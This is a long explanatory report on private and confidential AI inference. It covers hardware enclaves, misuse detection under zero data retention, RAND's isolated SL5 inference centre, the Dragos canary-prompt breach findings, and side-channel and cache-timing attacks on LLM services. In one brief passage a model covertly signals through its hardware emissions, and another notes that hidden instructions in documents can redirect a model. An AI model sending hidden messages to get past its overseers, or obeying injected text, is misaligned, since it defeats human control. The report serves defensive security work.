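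Apple allows the most thorough inspection of software, but it also designs the chips, writes the operating system and runs the servers. Meta uses AMD processors and Nvidia accelerators, so other companies vouch for the hardware. A researcher who distrusts the operator might reasonably prefer either Apple's openness or Meta's separation of roles, but neither company fully offers both.

*Private AI clouds are the future of inference* points out that in all three, the server has to read users' messages so that the model can process them, whereas the server in an end-to-end encrypted messaging service never needs to. Users must therefore trust the hardware maker, the relay operators and any system that monitors for abuse.

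### Where OpenAI's test stands

OpenAI started later and has moved quickly. On 25 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman announced that a small group of business customers had begun testing Private Inference. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that prompts and answers stay encrypted except inside isolated hardware whose security others can verify, and that in theory OpenAI's own engineers cannot see them during processing. The product is in alpha, an early test stage. OpenAI is still adding servers that support confidential computing and has given no date for general release. It has not announced a price, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (凤凰网, 2026).

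OpenAI's published white paper covers the other half of the same offer, a method for detecting misuse called Private Safety Processing. Private Inference is meant to stop OpenAI from seeing text while the model works on it, and Private Safety Processing governs what happens to the record afterwards. The white paper therefore does not give a technical account of the enclaves that customers are now testing.

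An OpenAI job advertisement describes a more ambitious goal of keeping users' data private "even from OpenAI" in ChatGPT, the API and future devices. For now the test covers only businesses. The related promise of zero data retention, under which OpenAI doesn't keep prompts or answers after a request, also excludes consumer ChatGPT plans, including the paid Plus and Pro, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*.

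### What it costs in speed and in freedom to change

Encryption slows inference mainly at the connection between processor and accelerator. The weights cross this connection when the server loads the model, so the server takes longer to start. After that, only prompts and answers need to cross, which are small amounts of data, and the heavy computation runs inside the accelerator at close to normal speed. The slowdown should therefore be small for large models with long inputs, and larger for small models or systems that keep moving cached data back and forth.

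Nvidia advertises nearly identical throughput with and without confidential computing on its Blackwell chips, but it sells those chips, so the claim needs outside confirmation. In *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Chrapek, Copik and colleagues at ETH Zurich measured a throughput loss of 4 to 8 percent on the H100, which dates from 2022. The loss shrank as batches and inputs grew. An operator who loses 8 percent needs about 9 percent more accelerators to serve the same customers (1 divided by 0.92). On a large fleet that is a lot of money, but it would not rule out confidential computing. These measurements don't settle what happens on current chips when one model runs across dozens of them.

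Enclaves also make software harder to maintain, though this is difficult to quantify. Engineers cannot attach a debugger to a live enclave, and every change to its code creates a new fingerprint that somebody ought to review. This conflicts with the quick patching that ordinary security requires. Attackers struck LMDeploy about half a day after the public advisory, and no auditor can reliably review a new release that fast. The operator must then choose between running known-vulnerable code for longer and asking clients to accept code that nobody outside has examined. A small loader like Anthropic's eases the problem, because most urgent fixes would be to code outside it.

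### Checking for misuse without reading the prompts

The main policy objection to confidential inference is that a provider that cannot read prompts cannot look for misuse in them. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports attempted fraud, sophisticated cyberattacks and the use of stolen customer credentials, and argues that the most sophisticated misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts. An attacker might ask for a network map in one session and a way to delete logs in another, and each request could pass for ordinary administration. A filter that examines one request and then discards it would miss the connection. Anthropic therefore began keeping business customers' data for 30 days with its model Fable 5, which many customers in regulated industries found hard to accept.

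The proposed answer is to have software read the requests inside the enclave. Anthropic has suggested that the trusted loader might run a request only if a safety classifier, a model that sorts text into harmless and dangerous, has signed it. If the classifier also ran in an enclave, the attestation report would cover its program, and clients could confirm that it releases only a signature or a short label.

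This would work well for single requests, except that outsiders couldn't check what the classifier looks for. Providers will want to keep its weights secret so that attackers can't practise against a copy. Outsiders could still check how much information leaves the enclave. A choice among 32 labels carries only five bits, far too little to copy a contract, but one bit is enough to reveal whether the contract mentions a particular merger.

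Detecting patterns across sessions requires stored data, and OpenAI and Anthropic have arrived at similar schemes for this. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that Anthropic still insisted on retention when OpenAI previewed its scheme in August 2026. Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You* explains how OpenAI's scheme works. When a classifier flags an exchange, or a sampling rule selects one, the system encrypts it and writes it to the customer's own cloud storage, where it must stay for 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index. If the customer manages its own keys, OpenAI's key alone cannot decrypt the record, and OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert.

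Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards also lets customers hold the data and the keys while automated systems search a rolling window of traffic. Anthropic scheduled a phased rollout from autumn 2026 and promised eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until the system is ready.

Software still has to decrypt these records to analyse them. If this happens on an ordinary server, the server's administrator could read them, and the promise again depends on policy. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that staff have no access, but it doesn't name any hardware that would prevent it. Running the analysis in an attested enclave would provide that protection.

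The schemes also differ in who acts on a warning. OpenAI receives the alert's category and can use it to decide on enforcement. Anthropic sends its flags to the customer, whose staff handle them. That suits a bank whose employee has leaked a password, but it is a poor defence when the customer is the attacker, because the attacker then receives the warning.

Both companies also need exceptions. OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child abuse material for manual review even under zero data retention. After written notice, it may also withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models, and its staff may then read flagged content where it sees a severe risk. Without attestation, a customer learns of such a change only if the provider announces it. If the service ran in an attested enclave whose code had no way to export text, the provider would have to install different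 code to let staff read it, and every client that checks the code's fingerprint would see that it had changed.

In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's private computing work, argues that such technology can strengthen safety checks as well as privacy, but lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the challenges. Appeals are difficult because a provider that has seen only the classifier's label cannot tell whether it was wrong. OpenAI lets customers contest a decision by sending in the relevant text, so a law firm that was wrongly flagged may have to show OpenAI the document it was using private inference to protect.

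## The case for inference centres built to resist states

Ordinary cloud security and confidential computing both leave a deployed model in a building full of other people's servers, which an intelligence service can exploit. A Chinese company "can simply rent the server next door", as Feldman (2026) points out in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*. The enclaves used in confidential computing limit what such a neighbour can reach, but Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) note in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. They add that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on an enclave in the server's main processor to isolate memory and verify code. A state that compromises that processor, or gets a technician hired at the site, may defeat both cloud security and confidential computing.

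Supporters of the third view conclude that some models should run in buildings designed solely for that purpose, with few users and almost no outside connections. They propose this only for models valuable enough to justify an operation by an attacker in OC5, RAND's highest class.

The leading developers cannot withstand such an operation today. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). The exact rating is therefore uncertain, but Anthropic itself said in its August risk report that state attackers who chain together unknown flaws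 are "out of scope" for its current safeguards.

### RAND's secure inference data centre

In August 2026 RAND published a strategy for a "secure inference data center", a purpose-built SL5 site for models that have finished training. Leaving out training makes the site much easier to secure, because it doesn't need researchers who change code every day or a constant supply of new training data.

RAND divides the site into realms, groups of machines separated so that an intruder in one cannot simply move to the next. Data crosses between realms through data diodes, links that physically carry data in only one direction. In a common type of diode, a light source sits at one end of a glass fibre and a light sensor at the other. The sensor cannot emit light, so an intruder cannot use a stolen password or a software bug to send data backwards. A firewall gives a weaker guarantee because it is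 software whose rules an attacker may be able to change. A diode also prevents the receiver from confirming that a message arrived, which ordinary internet protocols require, so the sender has to repeat messages or add redundant data.

The second main element is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification for every possible input, whereas testing covers only the inputs that somebody tried. RAND applies formal verification to the protocols that carry messages between realms. It also limits the whole design, from concept to circuits, to the features that the site needs.

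A simple site built on these principles might have an outer realm that deals with users and an inner realm that holds the weights and accelerators. An intelligence analyst who wants a summary of some intercepted messages would type the request at a terminal on a private network. Strangers who scan the internet for open ports cannot reach this network, which removes most of the attacks that honeypots record.

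The outer realm checks the analyst's identity, puts the request into a fixed format and sends it inward through a diode. An intruder who has taken over the outer realm can also send requests, but can't explore the inner realm. Break-ins like the one at the LMDeploy decoy usually depend on replies, but here the only reply a probe can get is an answer from the model.

At the inner end of the diode, a short verified program rejects anything in the message that departs from the format. This removes the kind of message-handling fault behind ShadowMQ. The model then computes the summary using software that engineers installed when they commissioned the site. The software does not fetch updates, so a poisoned release like LiteLLM's could get in only during a planned replacement.

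Another verified program confirms that the answer is text of a permitted length before it leaves through a second, outward-pointing diode. An intruder in the inner realm therefore cannot open a connection and copy out the weights as a file. Restricted physical access guards against the remaining shortcut, which is for a technician to carry out a disk or attach a probe to a memory chip.

Some attacks would still work. One of the intercepted messages may contain hidden instructions to the model, and no proof covers the model's response, because nobody knows how to write a full specification of how a neural network should answer. The two diodes also form a loop, so an attacker with a valid account can question the model and read its answers. If somebody altered a chip at the factory, the operator will install it along with the others.

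### How much code engineers can prove correct

The programs between realms have to be short because proofs take a lot of work. Galois' *High Voltage* describes a test that RAND's Center on AI, Security and Technology conceived and funded. Galois, a company that specialises in formal methods, and Math, Inc. are using AI to help verify about 1,200 lines of WireGuard, a program in the Linux operating system that sets up encrypted connections. They want a machine-checked proof that the code follows its protocol and never misuses memory. They consider the job infeasible with traditional manual methods in the time they have set.

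By comparison, Nevo's 2025 essay *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* notes that the code of a leading AI lab can run to billions of lines. One billion lines is more than 800,000 times the length of the WireGuard test. AI may shrink this gap quickly, but for now RAND's approach makes sense only because it puts a small amount of verified code at the boundaries and accepts unverified code behind them.

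Designers could also simplify the chip. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes an accelerator that can only perform inference. It would keep the weights in a separate area from inputs and outputs, connect the two areas by fixed pathways, and have no general-purpose commands that an attacker could use to copy the weights. Such a chip would limit the damage from faulty software even if nobody had proved the software correct.

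### The SL5 Standard and its long lead times

Thiergart and colleagues are writing requirements for a whole AI lab, whereas RAND has designed one kind of building. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort founded in March 2025 and made up of about 100 technical specialists from AI labs, government and data centre companies. The first version of their standard (0.1, March 2026) adds requirements to NIST's catalogue of security controls. Unlike RAND's 2024 security levels, it covers integrity and availability as well as theft.

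The Task Force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to activate it within six months of deciding to. A lab cannot build a shielded facility or redesign a chip in six months, so Thiergart and colleagues begin with the requirements that take years and leave most other controls for later versions.

The buildings follow US government rules for rooms that hold the most sensitive intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, usually without windows, and everyone enters through a pair of interlocking doors. Shielding stops radio signals that might reveal what the machines are computing. Racks that process protected models need a further 100 decibels of shielding, which cuts a signal's power by a factor of 10 billion. The extra shielding is partly a precaution against the models themselves, since an advanced model might vary its hardware's emissions to send a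 hidden message.

Chips take even longer to change. Features such as memory that the host computer cannot read can't be added to a finished chip, so buyers have to specify them before the manufacturer finalises the design. Physical protection is further behind. *AI Security Priorities* reports estimates from leading firms that hardware able to resist tampering by a state would take 18 months to four years to develop. Counted from the paper's publication in July 2026, the hardware would be ready between early 2028 and mid-2030, so on the slower estimates it would miss the Task Force's target.

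Staff are a third long-term problem. Only people in the highest of five vetting tiers may enter the protected areas unescorted, and two of them must be present at all times. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet people well enough to guard against this class of attacker, and they list whether the government has to help as an open question.

The network has no outside connections. Inside it, the weights sit in "weight enclaves", which are isolated groups of machines in a single building rather than the shielded parts of a processor described earlier. These machines run only code that has passed testing and carries a valid signature, and the amount of data they can send out is capped.

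The standard is a poor template for a public service, and it isn't meant to be one. Its main use case is a lab close to automating its own AI research, where most of a model's value would come from internal work. RAND's design, by contrast, assumes users who send requests from outside the protected realm. In a talk, Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, listed whether inference could continue at all under SL5 as an unsolved problem. RAND says it can, for a limited group.

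### The argument for government help

Nevo, who helped write RAND's 2024 report, argues that companies will not pay for this level of security on their own. A company bears only part of the harm from a breach. If a foreign state plants a back door for use in a future war, for example, the company's peacetime profits don't suffer. Companies also compete closely, so one that spends heavily on security when its rivals don't falls behind. Nevo noted that in 2025 Google DeepMind planned only SL2 protection even for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties.

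The government also has technology and expertise that can't be bought elsewhere. It holds anti-tamper technology that it has not always shared, and its agencies can imitate a state attacker better than commercial testers can. Nevo suggests quarterly exercises in which the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA attack important AI systems by exploiting previously unknown software flaws, physically breaking in and deceiving staff.

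For facilities, Nevo proposes a feasibility study, then small pilot sites that run models but don't train them, and finally full-scale sites that the government owns and runs with private partners. The last stage would cost tens of billions of dollars. Starting with inference is sensible because it avoids much of the staffing trouble that SL5 would cause a research lab. Thiergart pointed out that labs employ many foreign engineers, that US security clearances take too long and that leading researchers won't move to a data centre in the desert. A site that only runs finished models needs few of these people.

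Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington must treat lab security as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. The case for public money is strongest where the harm falls on the public, as with a back door in a model the armed forces use. It is weaker for theft, because a company already stands to lose a great deal if a competitor obtains its weights.

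### What isolation costs

Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, list availability, connectivity, the flow of materials and the presence of people among the areas where protecting a site conflicts with its mission. RAND accepts such limits in its own design, which it says does not suit general use because of its restricted connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access.

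Limited connectivity reduces usefulness the most. A model in such a site cannot search the web or access a remote code base, and it has information about recent events only if somebody brings the documents in. Many of the coding agents that companies now pay for would not work there.

Keeping the software fixed slows improvement, because an operator cannot install a better model or a faster serving program until engineers have checked it and repeated any affected proofs. Known bugs also remain for longer. This matters less than in an ordinary cluster, because few people can send anything to the vulnerable program, but a hostile document could still reach it.

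Each answer costs more when a model has few users, because the serving software has fewer requests to batch together. If a shared cluster handles 40 requests in a batch and an isolated site handles four, moving the weights costs ten times as much per request at the isolated site. The building and guards add a further cost that doesn't depend on how many people use the model.

MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* argues that defences would cost far less, and could be added to existing sites, if defenders tolerated a small leak. At 5 kilobits per second, a thief would need more than three years to copy a model with 70 billion weights. But the same leak would carry a 256-bit encryption key in about a twentieth of a second and a page of text in a few seconds. The cheaper approach therefore suits an owner who worries mainly about theft of the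 weights, but not one who needs to keep prompts secret from a foreign state.

### Whether such a site is useful without a mass market

The obvious objection to an inference centre built to resist states is that no company could sell a popular model from it. Thiergart and colleagues require operators to hold all outside data, including prompts, in a staging area until software has screened it for attacks. If a service received a billion prompts a day and its filter wrongly flagged one in a thousand, the operator would quarantine a million harmless prompts daily. Thiergart and colleagues also concede that the best available filters do not stop sophisticated attackers.

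RAND doesn't contest the point, and recommends its design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. National security is the most convincing of these uses. Intelligence and military staff already work in closed rooms on separate networks, so they would give up little by adopting the design. *Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026), a report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, also argues that isolated AI systems are a strategic necessity.

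Emergency response is a less suitable use for such a centre. In its summary, RAND promises confidentiality and integrity but does not mention availability, which is what an emergency service needs most. One missile or power cut could also disable a single fortified building, so an operator would need at least two.

RAND's reply also does not fully address theft. If a developer runs a model in a secure site and sells the same model through an ordinary cloud, a spy will steal the cloud copy. The secure site still protects the analyst's prompts and guards the answers against tampering, but it protects the weights only if the developer keeps the model off the open market. Few companies will give up that income voluntarily. The Task Force expects the lost income to shrink as labs earn more from their own automated research and less from customers, but nobody has yet tested that forecast.

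### Progress towards a working site

There is no public sign that anyone has built or started building an inference centre to SL5, although a government could have done so in secret. Nevo wrote in 2025 that no existing facility or plan could both make full use of frontier models and defend them against the most capable states. RAND is more optimistic and considers its own design possible today with proven technologies. The individual technologies, diodes and formal proofs, have long records in other fields, but nobody has tested the combination against a skilled attacker. In August 2026 RAND was still urging others to start detailed design and prototyping.

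Most of the visible activity is in writing standards. At the NIST workshop in July 2026, RAND was due to present a standard for SL3, two levels below its proposed site, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation was due to present a framework for AI data centre security. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief for contributions to the SL5 Standard, but state that this does not imply endorsement. According to the project's own page, the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, labs are likely to automate AI research before they reach SL5.

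## How prompts and answers leak from inference services

Most organisations send their prompts to commercial hosts and rely on a privacy setting, a contract and the host's ordinary security. Few will ever run a model in a building designed to resist attacks by states. HD Moore, chief research officer of the industrial cybersecurity company Dragos, tested the commercial hosts' protections between July and November 2026. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that attackers had broken into three providers and that some services ignored customers' requests for zero data retention.

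### A different secret in every prompt

Moore's team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each contained web links and login credentials that appeared nowhere else, including keys to Amazon Web Services cloud accounts. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* explains that the keys were real but opened empty accounts that logged every attempt to use them. If anybody tried a key, Dragos knew that somebody had extracted it from a particular prompt and could look up the model, router and privacy setting that prompt had used.

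The team also traced the routes that prompts took. Each request included the address of an image on a Dragos server, so any system that fetched the image revealed its network address and the time of the fetch. The team put small errors in other requests, because a router often includes the next machine's error message in its own, which exposes the chain of machines. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes and found several hundred that included a system it could not identify.

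### Three break-ins that the providers had missed

The earliest of the three break-ins began in mid-July, and none of the providers knew about theirs until Dragos told them. The largest involved about 200 AWS keys that Dragos had sent as bait, each in a single request to one provider, during a few short periods in late October. According to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), the attacker stole every request Dragos sent in those periods. The attacker tried some of the keys within hours, searched the accounts for files and more passwords, and attempted to create new users to keep access. The providers were processing real customers' prompts alongside the bait, so Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied those too.

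Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos infers that the attacker was copying traffic as it entered the provider's systems, before it reached the serving software. KBY Technologies points out that nobody has confirmed this interpretation. If Dragos is right, no retention setting could have protected those requests, because the attacker copied them before the provider could apply one. In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests were marked for zero data retention.

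Storing no prompts limits the damage from a short break-in. Suppose a provider stores prompts for r days, and an attacker with access to both the store and the live traffic goes unnoticed for d days. The attacker can take r + d days of prompts, or only d days if the provider stores nothing. With a 30-day store, such as Anthropic's for Fable 5, a one-day break-in would expose 31 days of prompts instead of one, and a 100-day break-in would expose 130 days instead of 100. Retention rules therefore help much less against an intruder who goes unnoticed for months, like the one Dragos found.

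Dragos has not named the three providers, but one of them may be Together AI, which hosts openly available models. Together AI told customers in *Security event* about a leak of prompts from June and July 2026. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the leak to an AI coding agent that put a credential for a private online repository into the company's public code. The repository held samples of customers' prompts that Together had collected for software testing, and an intruder used the credential to download them. The stolen material included five decoy credentials that security researchers had planted.

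Other providers reported leaks the same autumn:

- Fireworks AI, another model host, had its second security incident, which exposed some users' chats with the AI assistant in the note-taking program Notion, according to Ofonagoro (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts*.
- The AI platform 302.ai left a storage area open that held more than 144,000 chat logs. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) adds that nobody has confirmed any malicious access.
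- An intruder at NEAR AI could have watched live requests on one server, including some in its confidential mode, as NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) acknowledges.

Ordinary cloud security, done well, covers published credentials, open storage areas and flaws in serving software. But Together's customers could not check whether the company scanned its code for credentials, and they may not have known that it was keeping samples of prompts at all.

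### Companies that customers let in

Several of the leaks Dragos found happened without a break-in. On one marketplace for inference, each request goes to whichever seller offers the lowest price. Some sellers undercut the rest, switched on request logging and collected the prompts. They seem to have been individuals with home internet connections. One, using a Mac in France, took passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in to Dragos's servers.

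A customer could end up on this marketplace without choosing it. Dragos found a separate router whose operator forwarded some of its traffic there without telling anyone. The operator has since told Dragos that the forwarding stopped. Another seller adds about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt.

The most disputed finding concerns a Chinese AI lab whose systems opened the secret links in more than half of the prompts that Dragos sent to its models, including about two thirds of those marked "no data collection" or zero data retention. Dragos's post did not name the lab. Le Monde Informatique's *MiniMax visé par des soupçons d'exposition de données* (2026) cites a Reuters report of 26 November that links sent to MiniMax's models had been opened despite requests not to collect or retain data. The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026) relays that Dragos had identified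 MiniMax as the company.

MiniMax had published its own explanation two days earlier. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) summarises it. A security monitoring system extracted web addresses from some forwarded requests, stored them in a log and automatically visited some of them. MiniMax has switched the system off on the routes it has confirmed and deleted the recorded addresses. Apart from those visits, it found no sign in the requests it checked that outsiders had seen prompts or answers.

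This plausibly explains most of the automatic visits, since security programs often open links to check for malware, but it doesn't explain everything Dragos saw. A program on another cloud tried to copy private code repositories mentioned in the prompts, but only for this lab's models. And 24 days after Dragos sent a prompt containing a secret link, somebody posted the link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app. Within two minutes, people opened it on three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai.

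Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of that link, so it concludes that whoever posted the link had a stored copy of the full prompt. But a log containing just the full link would be enough, and MiniMax says it kept such a log. The people in the chat may have been staff investigating Dragos's complaint. Either way, part of a prompt was stored for more than three weeks.

The same program visited links in prompts that Dragos sent to American hosts offering the lab's models. In these cases the prompts, or parts of them, went back to the lab, although a customer who picked an American host to keep data out of China would reasonably expect the host to run the model on its own servers. Atlas Cloud, a reseller of MiniMax models, has advised its customers to treat any secret they sent to three of those models as exposed.

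### What a zero data retention setting covers

In response to Dragos's findings, OpenRouter, a large gateway, removed three providers. It also withdrew zero data retention status from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's connection point for one model). That status had rested largely on providers' promises. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) says that researchers had flagged some of these endpoints and that the company withdrew the status from others as a precaution. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. OpenRouter plans to run similar tests continuously and to require evidence before it restores an endpoint's status.

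Even an honest provider's privacy promise covers less than many customers assume. OpenRouter applies a customer's privacy setting when it chooses a provider, but doesn't apply it to plugins and tools the customer adds, such as web search, which other companies may operate. Some providers promise not to train on prompts but keep them to look for abuse or meet legal duties, so a customer who only opts out of training may still leave copies with the provider. Some OpenAI features need stored data to work and can keep it even for customers with zero data retention.

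Customers can avoid some of these gaps. OpenRouter lets them restrict a request to endpoints with zero data retention, and Dragos recommends choosing providers directly instead of using marketplaces of resellers. Buying from the company that runs the model removes several parties from the route, but some risk remains. Dragos saw one large American provider still visiting a secret link more than two months after a single request to its search service. Dragos also suggests that developers plant their own canaries, which takes little effort and would reveal some thefts that their provider has missed.

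### What the Dragos method can and cannot establish

The traces that Dragos collected differ in strength:

| What Dragos saw | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker tries a planted AWS key | Somebody took the key from the prompt | Where on the route the theft happened |
| A program opens a planted link | A system searched the prompt for links | Whether anybody stored or read the rest |
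| People open a planted link weeks later | Somebody kept the link | Whether they had the whole prompt |

All of these alarms depend on somebody using the bait. A spy who wants a company's merger plans would read the prompt without using the AWS keys, and Dragos wouldn't detect it. Three breaches is therefore a minimum for the services it tested, and a service that set off no alarms isn't necessarily secure.

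The results do not give a leak rate for the industry either. Dragos chose which services to test, and attackers looking for cloud keys may be more common at cheap hosts than at the leading developers. Dragos also sells security products, and its post urges companies to use canaries. The findings are more credible because OpenRouter acted on them, MiniMax admitted to visiting links, and Together found researchers' decoys among its stolen data.

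### What packet sizes and timing reveal

Someone who only watches a customer's internet connection can also learn something about a conversation. Chat services usually stream an answer, sending each piece of text as soon as the model has generated it. TLS encryption hides the characters but adds a nearly fixed amount of data to each piece:

size of encrypted piece ≈ length of text + constant

A Wi-Fi owner, a telephone company or a government can see the size of each encrypted piece of a streamed answer and subtract the constant overhead. If each piece holds one token, the observer gets the length of every token in the answer.

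Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues recovered the text of chatbot answers from the lengths of the encrypted pieces in which a service sends them (*What Was Your Prompt?*, 2024). They trained a language model to guess which sentences would fit a given sequence of lengths. They accurately reconstructed 29 percent of the answers they intercepted and inferred the topic of 55 percent. OpenAI and the network company Cloudflare responded by padding the pieces with extra data to disguise their lengths.

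McDonald and Bar Or (2025) of Microsoft showed in *Whisper Leak* that a service can reveal the topic of an encrypted conversation even if it sends several tokens together. They wrote 100 versions of a question about one sensitive topic, the legality of money laundering, and mixed them with 11,716 unrelated questions. They recorded the sizes and timing of the encrypted answers from 28 models and trained classifiers to detect the topic, without trying to reconstruct any text. For many models, the classifiers scored above 98 percent on a measure that combines precision (the share of flagged conversations that were about the topic) with recall (the share of conversations about the topic that were flagged).

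A high score in a balanced test can mean little in mass surveillance, where the target topic is rare. If a watcher monitors 10,000 ordinary conversations and one about money laundering, a classifier that wrongly flags 1 percent of ordinary conversations would raise 100 false alarms for one real case. McDonald and Bar Or therefore also considered this ratio of 10,000 to one. For many models, they could set the classifier strictly enough to raise no false alarms and still find 5 to 20 percent of the target conversations.

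That result is less certain than it sounds, because the experiment had few ordinary questions for such a strict test. If a classifier makes no mistakes on n examples, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95 percent confidence). Even if all 11,716 unrelated questions had been used for testing, the true rate could be as high as about one in 3,900, or two to three false alarms per 10,000 conversations. Police looking for leads or a government looking for dissidents might tolerate that rate.

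OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI had deployed defences by the time Microsoft published the attack in November 2025. OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure cloud add a field of random text of varying length to each piece of a streamed answer. Microsoft judged that the attack was then no longer a practical risk on Azure. McDonald and Bar Or tested random padding, sending tokens in batches and injecting fake packets, and found that each weakened the attack but did not stop it completely. Customers can also switch off streaming, which leaves the observer with little more than the total length and time.

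Timing is harder to disguise than size because the differences come from methods that make inference faster. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. Predictable text passes the check and arrives in quick bursts, while unusual text arrives more slowly. *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (Carlini and Nasr, 2024) used such differences on open-source systems to distinguish topics, such as medical advice and coding help, with more than 90 percent precision. A provider could hide the pattern by releasing tokens at a fixed rate, but would lose some of the added speed. Confidential computing doesn't hide it, because the observer watches traffic outside the enclave.

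### What response times reveal about shared caches

An attacker can exploit another timing leak with only an account at the victim's provider, without access to the victim's connection. When a provider reuses the key-value cache from an earlier request, the answer starts sooner. If customers share the cache, an attacker can send a guess at somebody else's prompt and time the reply. A fast reply suggests that another customer recently sent the same text.

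Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested whether real services had this weakness. They sent a prompt repeatedly from one account so that the provider would cache it, then sent it from a second account. They compared the second account's response times with those for new prompts and tested whether the difference could be due to chance. They found caches shared between all customers at seven providers, including OpenAI. After they reported this to the providers, at least five made changes, such as separating the caches of different organisations.

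The audit showed that the leak existed, but guessing a whole prompt is much harder than confirming one. Suppose an attacker can narrow each of 20 unknown tokens to 50 candidates. Guessing all 20 at once could take 50^20 attempts, or about 10^34. If the attacker can confirm each token before guessing the next, the total falls to at most 50 × 20, or 1,000 attempts.

*I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), presented at the security conference NDSS, shows how an attacker can reconstruct another user's prompt one token at a time. The attack targeted SGLang, which at the time prioritized the waiting request that shared the longest opening with text in its cache. The attacker sends many requests that differ only in the next token and watches the order in which the answers return. The request with the correct token matches more of the cached text, so SGLang serves it ahead of the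 others. The attacker adds that token to the known text and repeats the process until the victim's prompt is complete. The attack works only if the attacker shares a server with the victim and the victim's text is still in the cache.

The difficulty of the attack depends heavily on how the cache is built. SGLang can match text token by token, whereas vLLM by default stores it in blocks of 16 tokens, so an attacker would have to guess a whole block before seeing any benefit. With 50 candidates per token, that could again take an impossible number of attempts. But standard documents contain few unknowns. An attacker who knows the fixed template a personnel department uses for dismissal letters might need to try only staff names.

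The most reliable fix is a separate cache for each customer. vLLM lets an operator add a secret value, called a salt, to requests, so that only requests with the same salt can share cached text. The provider can no longer reuse text across customers, but it can still reuse text within a single conversation, which saves more computation. If each organisation has one cache, colleagues still share it, which matters if the personnel department and the rest of the company use the same account.

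### Reasoning blocks that work in the wrong conversation

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Providers usually hide this text from customers, partly to stop competitors from training on it. The model may need the reasoning again at the next turn, though, and a provider that has promised zero data retention can't store it. Providers therefore encrypt the reasoning and send it to the customer's program. The program returns it with the next request, and the provider decrypts it for the model.

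In August 2026, researchers found that three major providers accepted encrypted reasoning blocks in sessions and with models other than those that had produced them. Encryption kept the text unreadable, but nothing tied a block to its original conversation. Someone who obtained a block from an application's logs might therefore be able to recover its contents by inserting it into a new conversation and asking the model about its earlier reasoning. Reasoning often restates the user's question and quotes from attached documents, so a company that deletes prompts from its logs but keeps the blocks could retain more sensitive material than it realises.

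To prevent this kind of replay, the provider can use a standard cryptographic remedy and bind the block to an account, a session and a model when encrypting it, so that decryption fails if any of them has changed. Binding it to all three would inconvenience customers who switch models halfway through a task or resume an old conversation. Binding it only to the account would avoid that and still stop outsiders, but it would not stop an employee from replaying a colleague's block.

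### Courts and governments

The law may also require a host to disclose prompts. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York, hearing the New York Times' copyright case, ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had deleted. The order applied to ChatGPT's free and personal paid plans and to business customers of the API without zero data retention. OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended that September.

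OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero data retention, because the company had no logs of theirs to preserve. The setting therefore worked better against a court than against Dragos's intruders. A promise to delete data after 30 days protects customers much less, because a judge can suspend the deletion while the data still exists.

Criminal investigators can ask for a particular person's records. In October 2025, Thomas Brewster reported for Forbes on the first known US warrant that required OpenAI to identify a user from prompts. A suspect who ran websites for child abuse material had shared two harmless ChatGPT prompts and their answers with an undercover agent. The prompts revealed nothing about the crime, but the account behind them could help identify the suspect. Records of who sent a prompt and when can therefore be more useful to an investigator than its text.

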